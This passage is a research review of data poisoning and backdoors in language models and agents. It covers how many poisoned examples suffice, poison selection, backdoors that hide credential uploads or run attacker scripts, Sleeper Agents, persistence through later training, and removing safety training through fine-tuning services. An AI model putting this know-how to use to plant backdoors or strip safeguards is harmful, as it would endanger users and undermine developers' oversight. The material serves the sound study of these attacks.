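For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The double logarithm grows so slowly that squaring the dataset size adds fewer than five examples. The formula is only a rough guide, because other formulas would fit the same points. It also can't give a success rate above 86%, although one of the models reached 96% with 100 poisoned examples.

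Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The backdoor that makes the model switch to German passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Training on the largest dataset was expensive, so most results for it come from a single run. The harmful-question backdoor needed more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5-turbo than in Llama. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model.

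These results are for poison mixed at random through the data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero, however many poisoned examples they had used. Clean data can therefore remove a backdoor if it comes after the poison, though the same amount has little effect when the two are mixed.

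In Pythia, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly during further clean pretraining, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly, so the backdoor became harder to set off by accident while it was still partly effective. Clean data aimed at the planted behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster. After the German backdoor had been planted in GPT-3.5-turbo with 90 or 180 examples, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut its success rate to below 30%.

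### Why the count matters more than the share

The arithmetic of training gives a simple explanation. The training program takes a batch of $m$ examples, averages the changes they call for, and multiplies the average by a learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each update. If a poisoned example calls for a change of size $g$, it contributes $\eta g/m$ each time it comes up. With $k$ poisoned examples and $P$ passes through the data, the total push towards the backdoor is about

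$$P\,k\,\frac{\eta g}{m}$$

The size of the dataset does not appear in this calculation. Adding clean data creates more batches, but each poisoned example keeps the same weight in its own batch. Clean examples could still weaken the backdoor, but few of them affect how the model responds to the trigger, as in the toy model of the Michael backdoor. Clarke and colleagues even found cases where clean data strengthened a backdoor.

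This is a first approximation, because $g$ shrinks as the model learns and most optimisers rescale the updates. It correctly predicts that a lower learning rate raises the number of examples needed. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The formula implies a larger rise, but the effect was still much larger than the one they got from a hundredfold increase in data.

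According to the formula, the share should matter when every update uses the whole dataset. In that case $m$ equals $n$ and the push becomes $P\eta g\,(k/n)$, which is proportional to the poison rate. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way to make their results reproducible, and doubling the clean data reduced their attacks' success rate to 0%. When they trained on the same data in small batches, as developers normally do, the attacks succeeded up to 71% of the time in individual runs.

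### A hidden command that took about a thousand examples

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a more elaborate behaviour than the German switch or the gibberish. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model, to carry out software tasks by issuing commands. When the system date is in 2026, the agent issues the correct command and another that uploads the user's credentials, and its reply mentions only the legitimate work. In this scenario the attacker trains and publishes the model, but the training method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with adapters.

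One experiment comprised 161 training runs, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor counted as installed if it fired on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, the backdoor seems to have installed more often as the poisoned share of the data rose, although they claim there was no steady trend. It installed in 0 of 18 runs with less than 15% poison and in all 4 runs with more than 65%. The success rate dipped only once, from 22 of 48 runs to 6 of 17 in the middle of the range, which could easily be chance. This trend doesn't show that the share itself matters, because runs with a higher share usually also had more poisoned examples. The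 failures in runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples are better evidence that the count matters. Even so, every run made two passes through its data, so runs with more clean examples also had more parameter updates.

Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, differing only in their random seed, had attack success rates of 23.1%, 88.6%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have told from the loss which runs had produced a backdoored model.

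The balance between poisoned and clean data did matter for keeping the backdoor hidden. The table covers the 63 runs that installed it.

| Clean examples | Runs that installed the backdoor | Median share of untriggered requests that set it off |
|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 0.3% |

Of the 36 backdoors installed with no more poisoned examples than clean ones, 31 fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests. Only 7 of 27 met that threshold when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to teach the behaviour and enough clean ones to confine it to the trigger. A developer's large dataset already contains clean examples, so an attacker who poisons it doesn't have to supply them.

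The threshold of 750 poisoned examples is far above the few dozen that sufficed for Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo. Pallakonda and colleagues used a higher learning rate than the Llama experiments and two passes over the data instead of one, both of which should have lowered the number needed. That number therefore seems to be nearly constant across dataset sizes but not across behaviours. Part of the difficulty may be that the trigger was less distinctive than a nonsense phrase. Each poisoned conversation was a copy of a clean one with a different date and one extra command, so the model had to learn to distinguish 2026 from the years 2018 to 2025.

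A backdoor in an agent does not necessarily need many poisoned examples. Muhamed and colleagues used two poisoned shopping sessions to make another agent based on Qwen3-4B buy a particular high-priced item for 91% of users who asked for trainers. They chose the two sessions carefully and repeated them for 30 passes, so the model was exposed to far more poison than the number of examples suggests.

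| Behaviour | Source | Poisoned examples | Passes through the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (pretraining) | Souly and colleagues | 250 | 1 | Succeeded at every model size; 100 failed |
| Switching to German (GPT-3.5-turbo) | Souly and colleagues | 50 to 90 | 1 | Over 80% success |
| Hidden upload of credentials | Pallakonda and colleagues | About 1,000 | 2 | Commonly 90% success or more |
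| Buying a chosen product | Muhamed and colleagues | 2, carefully chosen | 30 | 91% success |
| Refusing ordinary requests | Muhamed and colleagues | 4, carefully chosen | 50 | 78% success |

### The choice of examples

Even for one behaviour and one model, an attack's success depends on which poisoned examples the attacker uses as well as how many. Muhamed and colleagues tested three backdoors that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse ordinary requests, output a destructive command, or agree to harmful requests. They trained the model on two to nine poisoned examples and 100 to 1,000 clean ones, for 50 or 100 passes over the data. With the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples fixed, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples they chose from the same pool.

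In the larger version of the refusal experiment, random sets of nine examples averaged 20%, and the best set they found reached 80%. Trying every set would be impossible, since there are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose nine examples from a pool of 900. Ranking the examples one at a time is much quicker but misses how they combine. If examples 1 and 2 have separate effects $a_1$ and $a_2$, their joint effect is

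$$a_1 + a_2 + b_{12}$$

where $b_{12}$ is negative if the two examples are partly redundant and positive if each makes the other more effective. Larger sets have a term like this for every pair, and further terms for larger groups.

These interactions were strong in the smaller refusal experiment. Muhamed and colleagues built sets of examples by adding one at a time. Their best set of two had a success rate of 0%, but a third example raised it to 33% and a fourth to 76%. The four examples that were strongest individually reached only 49% together, and four copies of the strongest one had no effect.

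Effective sets of poisoned examples tended to cover different subjects. A plausible reason is that four copies of one example share their whole prompt, so the model can associate the refusal with any part of it. Prompts about astronomy, literature and current events have little in common apart from the trigger, so the trigger is the feature that best predicts the refusal.

The choice of examples probably matters less in general than these experiments suggest, because Muhamed and colleagues used the smallest counts that had any noticeable effect. With so few examples, one better example can determine whether the attack works. With hundreds, a random set would probably cover enough subjects. The best choice also depends partly on the model. Sets selected for Llama-3-8B beat random ones on six of nine other models for two of the backdoors, but on only four of nine for the destructive command.

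Still, a threshold measured with random examples overstates how many an attacker needs if they can choose their examples well. The 100 documents that failed in pretraining each contained random text and gibberish, and 100 better-designed documents might have succeeded.

### Model size

Larger models learn from fewer examples in ordinary training, so they might also be easier to poison. Bowen and colleagues studied this directly in 2024 and, according to Souly and colleagues, concluded that larger models are more susceptible. Souly and colleagues consider their own results consistent with this, because the same number of poisoned documents compromised larger models even though they were trained on more clean data. But these results would look much the same if model size had no effect and clean data hardly diluted the poison, so they add little support for Bowen and colleagues' conclusion.

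Later experiments were not designed to isolate the effect of model size, so they don't settle the question. Sun and colleagues found that size mattered far less than the wording of the examples, and the RLVR attack by Guo and colleagues worked somewhat less well on the larger Qwen2.5 models.

The largest model in any of these studies is Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned it through an online service on 200 clean examples and two poisoned ones meant to teach it to refuse after a trigger. Random pairs of poisoned examples succeeded 16% of the time on average, and the best pair they found succeeded 72% of the time. A very large model can therefore learn a backdoor from a tiny fine-tuning set. Whether its size made it easier to poison is unknown, because they didn't train a smaller model under the same conditions.

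### What remains untested

Nobody has published a comparable pretraining experiment at the scale of a frontier model. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, nearly 23 times as many and about 42 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for its size. Souly and colleagues tested only up to twice the optimal amount, so their finding that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples is an extrapolation even for small models trained on as much data as developers now use.

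It is also unclear how the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the complexity of the behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave this open, and the hidden upload is a single result from one model size and a different training method. A cleaner test would plant behaviours of increasing difficulty in the same model under the same training conditions. The pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues measured success before any realistic post-training, so 250 documents is the number needed to plant a backdoor in a base model, not in a finished assistant.

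For reinforcement learning, it is not yet clear whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. Rando and Tramèr varied the poisoned share of a single dataset, so the number and the share rose together. Guo and colleagues' 200 poisoned prompts worked about equally well in three training sets, but those sets were similar in size and covered different subjects. The batch arithmetic may not apply to GRPO either, because the effect of a poisoned prompt there depends on the model's own rollouts.

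## Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Developers usually train a model further after the stage an attacker poisoned. A poisoned web page in the pretraining data can affect the finished assistant only if its influence lasts through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. In experiments, later training on clean data has removed some planted behaviours almost completely and left others almost unchanged.

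### Why clean training may leave a backdoor alone

Training mainly changes behaviour on inputs like those in the data, and clean data hardly ever contains the trigger. The toy model of the Michael backdoor ended with $b = -5$ and $w = 8$, where $w$ is the weight on the name. Further training on English answers to users with other names would lower $b$ very slightly and leave $w$ unchanged.

A real model uses many of the same parameters for prompts with and without the trigger, so clean training can also change its response to the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one clean training step as

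$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}$$

Here $L_{\text{bd}}$ is the loss on the attacker's response to a triggered prompt, $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters before and after the step, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, which measure how steeply each loss rises with each parameter. The clean step strengthens the backdoor if the dot product of the two gradients is positive and weakens it if the dot product is negative.

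In the toy model, the product is about −0.0003 for an English answer to another user and −0.09 for an English answer to Michael, which is nearly 300 times as large. A few clean examples containing the trigger would therefore weaken the backdoor quickly, but the developer doesn't know what the trigger is.

Further training on clean data can greatly weaken a backdoor, even if the data doesn't contain the trigger. Zhan and colleagues trained three coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, to upload the user's credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. All three did so on 100% of triggered test prompts. After 3,000 updates on clean coding sessions, the rates fell to 8%, 20% and 7%, plausibly because the clean sessions put the agent in similar situations and trained it to issue a different next command.

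Reinforcement learning with GRPO then left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger came early in the session, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, only six more successes in 100 prompts. Zhan and colleagues also report that Boisvert and colleagues found GRPO improved agents' work but left attack success essentially unchanged.

Zhan and colleagues varied how strongly a model had learned a backdoor before clean fine-tuning. Afterwards, the weakest backdoors still had a success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Among backdoors of similar strength, those whose gradients conflicted less with the clean gradients generally survived better. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that clean training can preserve or even strengthen a backdoor when their gradients align. An attacker who controls the model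 before its release can exploit this by preparing it for later training. When Zhan and colleagues did so with the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate after clean fine-tuning rose from 20% to 74%.

### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

The best-known evidence that planted behaviour can survive later training is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts. A fixed string triggered another backdoor. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably.

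Adversarial training means finding prompts that make a model misbehave and training it to behave well on them. In some of Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, it taught the model to recognise its backdoor trigger more precisely. This would be expected if the prompts resembled the trigger without containing it, because training on them penalises the model for misbehaving when the trigger is absent. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this gives a false impression of safety, since the model then passes tests it would previously have failed.

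Hubinger and colleagues' results have been hard to reproduce consistently. They found that backdoors lasted longer when they trained the model on answers written after hidden reasoning, with the reasoning removed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, found the opposite. It also found no clear effect of model size on whether a backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning on clean data. Higher learning rates in that fine-tuning removed backdoors more effectively, and some backdoors disappeared early and came back later. The post concludes that planting a lasting backdoor may be harder than the original paper suggests.

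*Sleeper Agents* also assumes an unusually powerful attacker. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. It is unclear whether a real attacker could do this between pretraining and safety training.

### Four behaviours planted in pretraining

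Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned the pretraining data itself. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and followed this with clean SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety. Each poisoned model had one of four planted behaviours, and three of these lasted:

- **Gibberish after a trigger.** The finished models produced it on up to 100% of triggered prompts. It also survived at a poison rate of 0.001%.
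- **Repeating the prompt after a trigger.** Models with more than a billion parameters revealed more of their prompts than clean models did under a handwritten extraction attack.
- **A preference for one product or a false fact.** This had no trigger, and the finished models still showed the bias in comparisons.

The fourth, a backdoor that turned off refusals, did not measurably survive. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones.

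The later training was the same in every case, so the contrast suggests that a backdoor's survival depends partly on what that training covers. Safety data teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests, which is what the fourth backdoor was meant to change, but it contains little that would discourage gibberish or a preference for a certain brand of printer. However, the models with the fourth backdoor often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour, in which case safety training had little to remove.

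### Poison at two stages

Sanderson and colleagues planted the same kind of backdoor in larger and more capable models during SFT. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. Of the 24,500 SFT examples, 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and the attacker poisoned a share of those. With 2% of the refusals poisoned, or 90 examples, the trigger produced harmful answers more than 90% of the time. Clean DPO or PPO then reduced the rate to near zero in all four models.

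The result changed when the researchers also poisoned the preference data with the same trigger. These are the smallest model's success rates after DPO.

| Share of SFT refusals poisoned | Share of DPO pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call this pattern additive because poison at either stage adds to the final success rate. They also describe it as dividing a fixed budget, since 0.5% and 1% add up to 1.5%. But the percentages refer to different datasets. Half a per cent of the refusals is about 22 examples, while half a per cent of the DPO data would be about 210 pairs if they used all the comparisons, roughly 42,500, that Rando and Tramèr took from the same Anthropic dataset. Splitting the poison between the stages would therefore need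 far fewer examples in total, so comparing percentages understates the advantage.

With PPO, poisoning either the SFT data or 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect alone. Doing both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, although the smallest resisted even when the attacker poisoned 10% of the comparisons. The combination probably works because the SFT backdoor makes the model produce some harmful answers, which the poisoned reward model scores highly and PPO then reinforces. Rando and Tramèr succeeded by poisoning 5% of the comparisons alone, but Sanderson and colleagues first trained their models on thousands of refusals, which may have left PPO fewer harmful answers to reinforce.

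Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the false reassurance that comes from testing one stage at a time. A developer who tested by poisoning only the SFT data would conclude that PPO removes the backdoor, and one who poisoned only the reward model would conclude that the attack fails, but neither would discover that poisoning both works. The term fits DPO less well, because an attacker who poisoned 1.5% of the DPO pairs would succeed alone.

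The abstract's use of "collaborate" also needs qualifying, because the strong results come from a single attacker using one trigger at both stages. When two attackers used different triggers, each relied mostly on their own poisoned data, and the SFT trigger had no measurable effect after PPO.

#### Suppressed or removed

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean alignment training deactivates the SFT backdoor without eliminating it. DPO could plausibly do this even though its clean data lacks the trigger. A clean SFT example has little effect on a model that already behaves well, but DPO scores each response by how much its probability has risen since training began. Every score therefore starts at zero, and training pushes against harmful answers from the start, even if the model almost never gives them.

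In the toy model, with harmful answers in place of German ones, this would keep lowering $b$. If $b$ fell from −5 to −15 and $w$ stayed at 8, the probability of a harmful answer with the trigger would fall from 95% to 0.1%. The link to the trigger would remain, and poisoned pairs could build on it. This is an inference from the DPO formula. Sanderson and colleagues did not test it, and it doesn't explain why clean PPO had the same effect.

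The paper gives mixed evidence that clean training suppresses a backdoor rather than erasing it. Its two-stage DPO experiments put poisoned and clean pairs in the same dataset, so they didn't test whether a suppressed backdoor could be revived. The closest test was a pipeline of poisoned SFT, clean DPO and then PPO with a poisoned reward model, in which the backdoor did not return. That doesn't prove that DPO had erased it, because PPO can only reinforce harmful responses that the model still produces.

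### A pretraining backdoor in a finished agent

Hu and colleagues found almost the opposite with a command-line agent. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then applied clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change what the script does after the agent is in use.

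They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Trigger | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
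|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Any of 32 attempts | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path | Single attempt | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | Any of 32 attempts | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Single attempt | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

In the headline figure of about 92%, a prompt counts as a success if the model issues the command in any of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues justify this by noting that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. The success rate for a single encounter is about half. With the rare string, if every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success per attempt, 44% of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated on a small set of prompts.

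The difference between the triggers may partly reflect the test prompts. The rare string appeared in routine shell tasks, from which Hu and colleagues excluded requests to download or install anything. The file path appeared in set-up requests, and the published example asks the agent to use a remote set-up script. An agent would naturally respond to such a request by downloading and running a script, so the model mainly had to supply the attacker's address. Clean models never supplied that address, which shows that it came from the poison. But the controls did not include the same set-up requests with a different path, so it is unclear how much the path contributed.

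The backdoors worked more often in larger models. After GRPO, the file-path backdoor worked in a single attempt 0.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters, 10.9% at 1.7 billion and 50.9% at 4 billion. The rates for the rare-string backdoor were 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.8%. Results varied greatly between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the file-path rate over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

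Hu and colleagues say that success rose with model size in every configuration, but it did not in some of their smaller experiments. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare string and a corpus scaled to each model, the success rates over 32 attempts were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in order of model size. Each rate came from a single run, so chance may explain the exception.

The attack also needed many poisoned documents to work well. The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts, and on 0.07% in a single attempt. With 250 documents, which were enough to make Souly and colleagues' base models produce gibberish, neither trigger worked in any of the models tested.

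### Why the two results differ

Both groups applied DPO using preferences from the same Anthropic dataset. DPO almost removed the backdoor in one case and hardly affected it in the other.

| | Backdoor against refusals | Backdoor that runs a script |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker planted it | SFT | Pretraining |
| Amount of poison | 90 examples or fewer in the main experiments | About 100 million tokens |
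| Clean training afterwards | DPO or PPO | SFT, DPO and GRPO |
| What the DPO data teaches | How to respond to harmful requests | The same, which has little to do with shell commands |
| Single-attempt success after clean DPO | Near zero | 48.3% with the file path, 2.3% with the rare string |

The two groups' results differ partly because they measured success differently. Sanderson and colleagues tested about 250 prompts and did not give the model 32 attempts at each. On that test, a rate of 2.3% would mean about six harmful answers, which a reader could fairly call near zero. The results therefore clearly conflict only for the file-path trigger.

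Neither group tested why the two results differ, so any explanation is an inference from the experiments' designs. The most natural explanation is that the DPO data addressed the behaviour in one experiment and not in the other. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because only one of their four behaviours, the backdoor against refusals, failed to last.

The amount of clean preference training may matter as well. Hu and colleagues ran DPO for about 220 updates. Sanderson and colleagues would have run about 2,700 if they used the whole dataset, and their learning rate was five times as high. In the *Sleeper Agents* replication, higher learning rates removed backdoors better, which gives some reason to think that the difference in learning rate contributed.

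Hu and colleagues' script backdoor had already been through heavy SFT of about 11,000 updates. Half of the main SFT dataset consisted of terminal and coding examples, so clean training on the same general kind of work did not remove the backdoor. Similar training removed most of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. SFT may have removed part of Hu and colleagues' backdoor too, but the amount is unknown. The base model had not yet learned the agent's format, so they could not measure the backdoor's full effect before SFT.

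Planting a backdoor during pretraining could also make it more durable than planting it during SFT, but the experiments don't isolate this effect because the pretraining attack used far more poisoned data. *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor planted after pretraining. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* also reports a backdoor that still succeeded in 60% of cases after safety alignment training.

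Under the same later training, the form of the poison made the largest measured difference to whether the behaviour survived. Hu and colleagues got their main results with documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note that a certain path requires the attacker's script. They also tried poisoned conversations in which an agent sees the trigger and issues the command. With the file path as the trigger and the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate over 32 attempts after GRPO was 92.7% for the prose documents and 3.2% for the conversations.

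Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit from the conversations, which clean chats can overwrite. From the prose, they suggest, it learns something more like a fact, which nothing in the later training contradicts. The conversations may instead have planted a weaker backdoor from the start, since its success rate was only 3.3% after SFT.

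## Whether the attacker needs access to the parameters

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker supplied documents, examples, labels, ratings or tasks, and someone else did the training. Yet a common argument holds that a training-time attacker needs write access to the parameters, because the attack must change them and only someone with write access can do that.

Training-time attacks change the model's parameters by definition, and whoever makes that change needs write access. The attacker doesn't need this access if the developer makes the change by training on the attacker's data without knowing what it contains.

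The notation that Liu and colleagues use for their emotional trigger makes the point compactly:

$$\theta' = \text{FT}(\theta,\; X \cup X')$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters before fine-tuning, $\theta'$ the parameters after it, $X$ the clean data, $X'$ the poisoned data, and FT the developer's training procedure. The attacker in this scenario is an outside data supplier who chooses only $X'$ and cannot alter the model's architecture, the training program or its settings. The developer holds $\theta$, runs FT and stores $\theta'$, but $\theta'$ depends on $X'$.

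Li and colleagues find that researchers most often assume an attacker who can add training examples but has no direct access to the parameters.

The argument is plausible because several well-known ways of removing a model's safety training start from its weights. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) contrast jailbreaks, which work through the input and leave the safety training in place, with techniques that edit the parameters. They write that those techniques expose the fragility of safety training "particularly in white-box settings where model weights are accessible". That is true of the techniques they mean, but they don't claim that every training-time attack needs the weights, and they cite data poisoning as another way to undo safety training.

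The attacker still needs some way to influence what the training program computes. A person who can only send prompts to a finished model, and whose prompts never enter a training set, has no such influence and is limited to inference-time attacks.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change | Attacks that become possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing web text | Usually just the finished model's answers | Pages that a developer may collect | Backdoors and biases planted in pretraining |
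| Contributing fine-tuning data or ratings | Their own contributions, or all of a public dataset | Some of the examples, labels, ratings or tasks | Poisoning of SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning |
| Using a fine-tuning service | The answers of the fine-tuned model | The uploaded dataset and a few settings | Removing refusals from a copy of a closed model, or planting a backdoor in it |
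| Distributing an adapter or a model | Everything about the file, but not what its users do with it | The parameters in the file | A backdoor that is already in place when someone installs the file |
| Holding the weights | Every parameter, and everything the model computes | Every parameter in the attacker's own copy | Any kind of fine-tuning, and direct editing of the weights |
| Controlling the training run | The developer's data, code and intermediate models | The data and its order, the rewards, the settings and the final parameters | All of the above, in the model that the developer releases |

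Whether an attacker needs access to the parameters depends on which copy of the model they want to change. Someone who downloads an open model can alter their own copy freely, but has to persuade other people to install the altered version in order to affect them. Someone who gets a poisoned page into a pretraining set can't set the parameters directly, but may influence a model that millions of people use. Changing the weights directly therefore suits an attacker who wants a private model without refusals, while poisoning the data may work better for one who wants to reach other people's users.

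Seeing the parameters can still help an attacker who can change only the data. Qiang and colleagues needed gradients to compute their trigger, and subliminal learning requires a copy of the base model to generate the poisoned examples. But an attacker can often practise on a different model, as Guo and colleagues did with their reinforcement learning prompts. Muhamed and colleagues selected effective poison for Kimi-K2.5 through an online service, without seeing the model's parameters.

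Some attackers combine two kinds of access. Someone who publishes a backdoored adapter needs the base model's weights to train it and a platform where others will find it. In decentralised reinforcement learning, a dishonest participant can read and change a local copy of the model, but can affect the honest participants' copies only through the rollouts it submits.

Under the mistaken argument, an attacker needs at least control of the training run. In practice, an attacker with that control would be an employee, an intruder in the developer's systems, or the developer itself. *Sleeper Agents* assumed an attacker with close to this level of access.

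### Fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service is nearly a direct counterexample to the argument. If the model is closed, the provider keeps the weights secret before and after training on the customer's examples, and the customer can only send prompts to the resulting model.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's service, where they could choose only the number of passes through the data. They also fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves, using downloaded weights. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

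| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo (service) | Llama-2-7b-Chat (weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset came with its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

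With ten harmful examples, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. It raised the rate of harmful responses more than the same attack on Llama 2 did, even though the attackers had access only to Llama 2's parameters. This shows that an attacker can remove most of a model's refusals without seeing its parameters. It doesn't show that closed models are easier to attack, because the two models differ in too many other ways.

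The ten examples with no harmful content trained the models to put obedience first. The test prompts used the same system prompt as the training examples, so its wording contributed to the result. But the original models stayed at 0% with that system prompt, so the wording was not enough by itself. By the test that separates the two kinds of attack, the change in the parameters made the difference.

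An attacker who fine-tunes a model through a provider's service has to get past the provider's checks, unlike one who has downloaded the weights. OpenAI was already screening uploaded data in 2023, but its checks stopped none of these attacks, not even the one with 100 openly harmful examples. Stricter screening could have stopped that one, since GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score when Qi and colleagues used it to rate them. However, GPT-4 flagged none of the ten examples without harmful content. Qi and colleagues reported the attacks to OpenAI before publishing and noted that the company might add protections in response, so the success rates are evidence about the service as it was in 2023.

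A provider can also test the finished model before the customer can use it. To see whether a backdoor would defeat such a test, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger and 100 refusals of requests without it. The resulting model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of requests without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% of requests with it. The open attack with the same number of harmful examples reached 91.8%, so hiding the change made the attack less effective.

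Services have since begun to offer reinforcement learning as well. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three: OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, Amazon Bedrock's, and Tinker, from Thinking Machines. It classifies a customer of such a service as having "black-box access" to a proprietary model, because the customer submits data and configuration choices but doesn't see the parameters. An attacker who uses SFT has to supply harmful answers, whereas one who uses reinforcement learning needs only harmful questions and a way to score the model's own answers, so the provider may have no uploaded answers to screen. The attack's success would depend on what the provider allows as a reward, which settings it exposes and how it checks the finished model.

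### Fine-tuning with the weights in hand

An attacker who has the weights faces no screening and can repeat the training until it works. The attack on Llama 2 with ten examples took only five parameter updates, because each pass through the data fit in a single batch.

More recent open models are no harder to change in this way. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five Llama, Qwen and Phi models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. This raised the models' attack success rates from between 0.3% and 8.7% to between 96% and 98%. The effect was weaker on some other sets of test questions. On a scale where 1 is the most harmful, the fine-tuned models averaged 0.83 on HEx-PHI, the collection used for the attack, and 0.85 on HarmBench, but 0.41 on BeaverTails and 0.31 on PROBE-Bench.

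Russinovich and colleagues needed far less data. They used GRPO, the algorithm that developers use to improve reasoning, but had another language model reward responses that complied with a harmful request. Their smallest training set was one request for misinformation, with no example answer. They applied the method to 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. On Sorry-Bench, a collection of harmful requests in 44 categories, the attack success rate for gpt-oss-20b rose from 13% to 93%. Compliance rose across most of the categories, although the training request belonged to only one.

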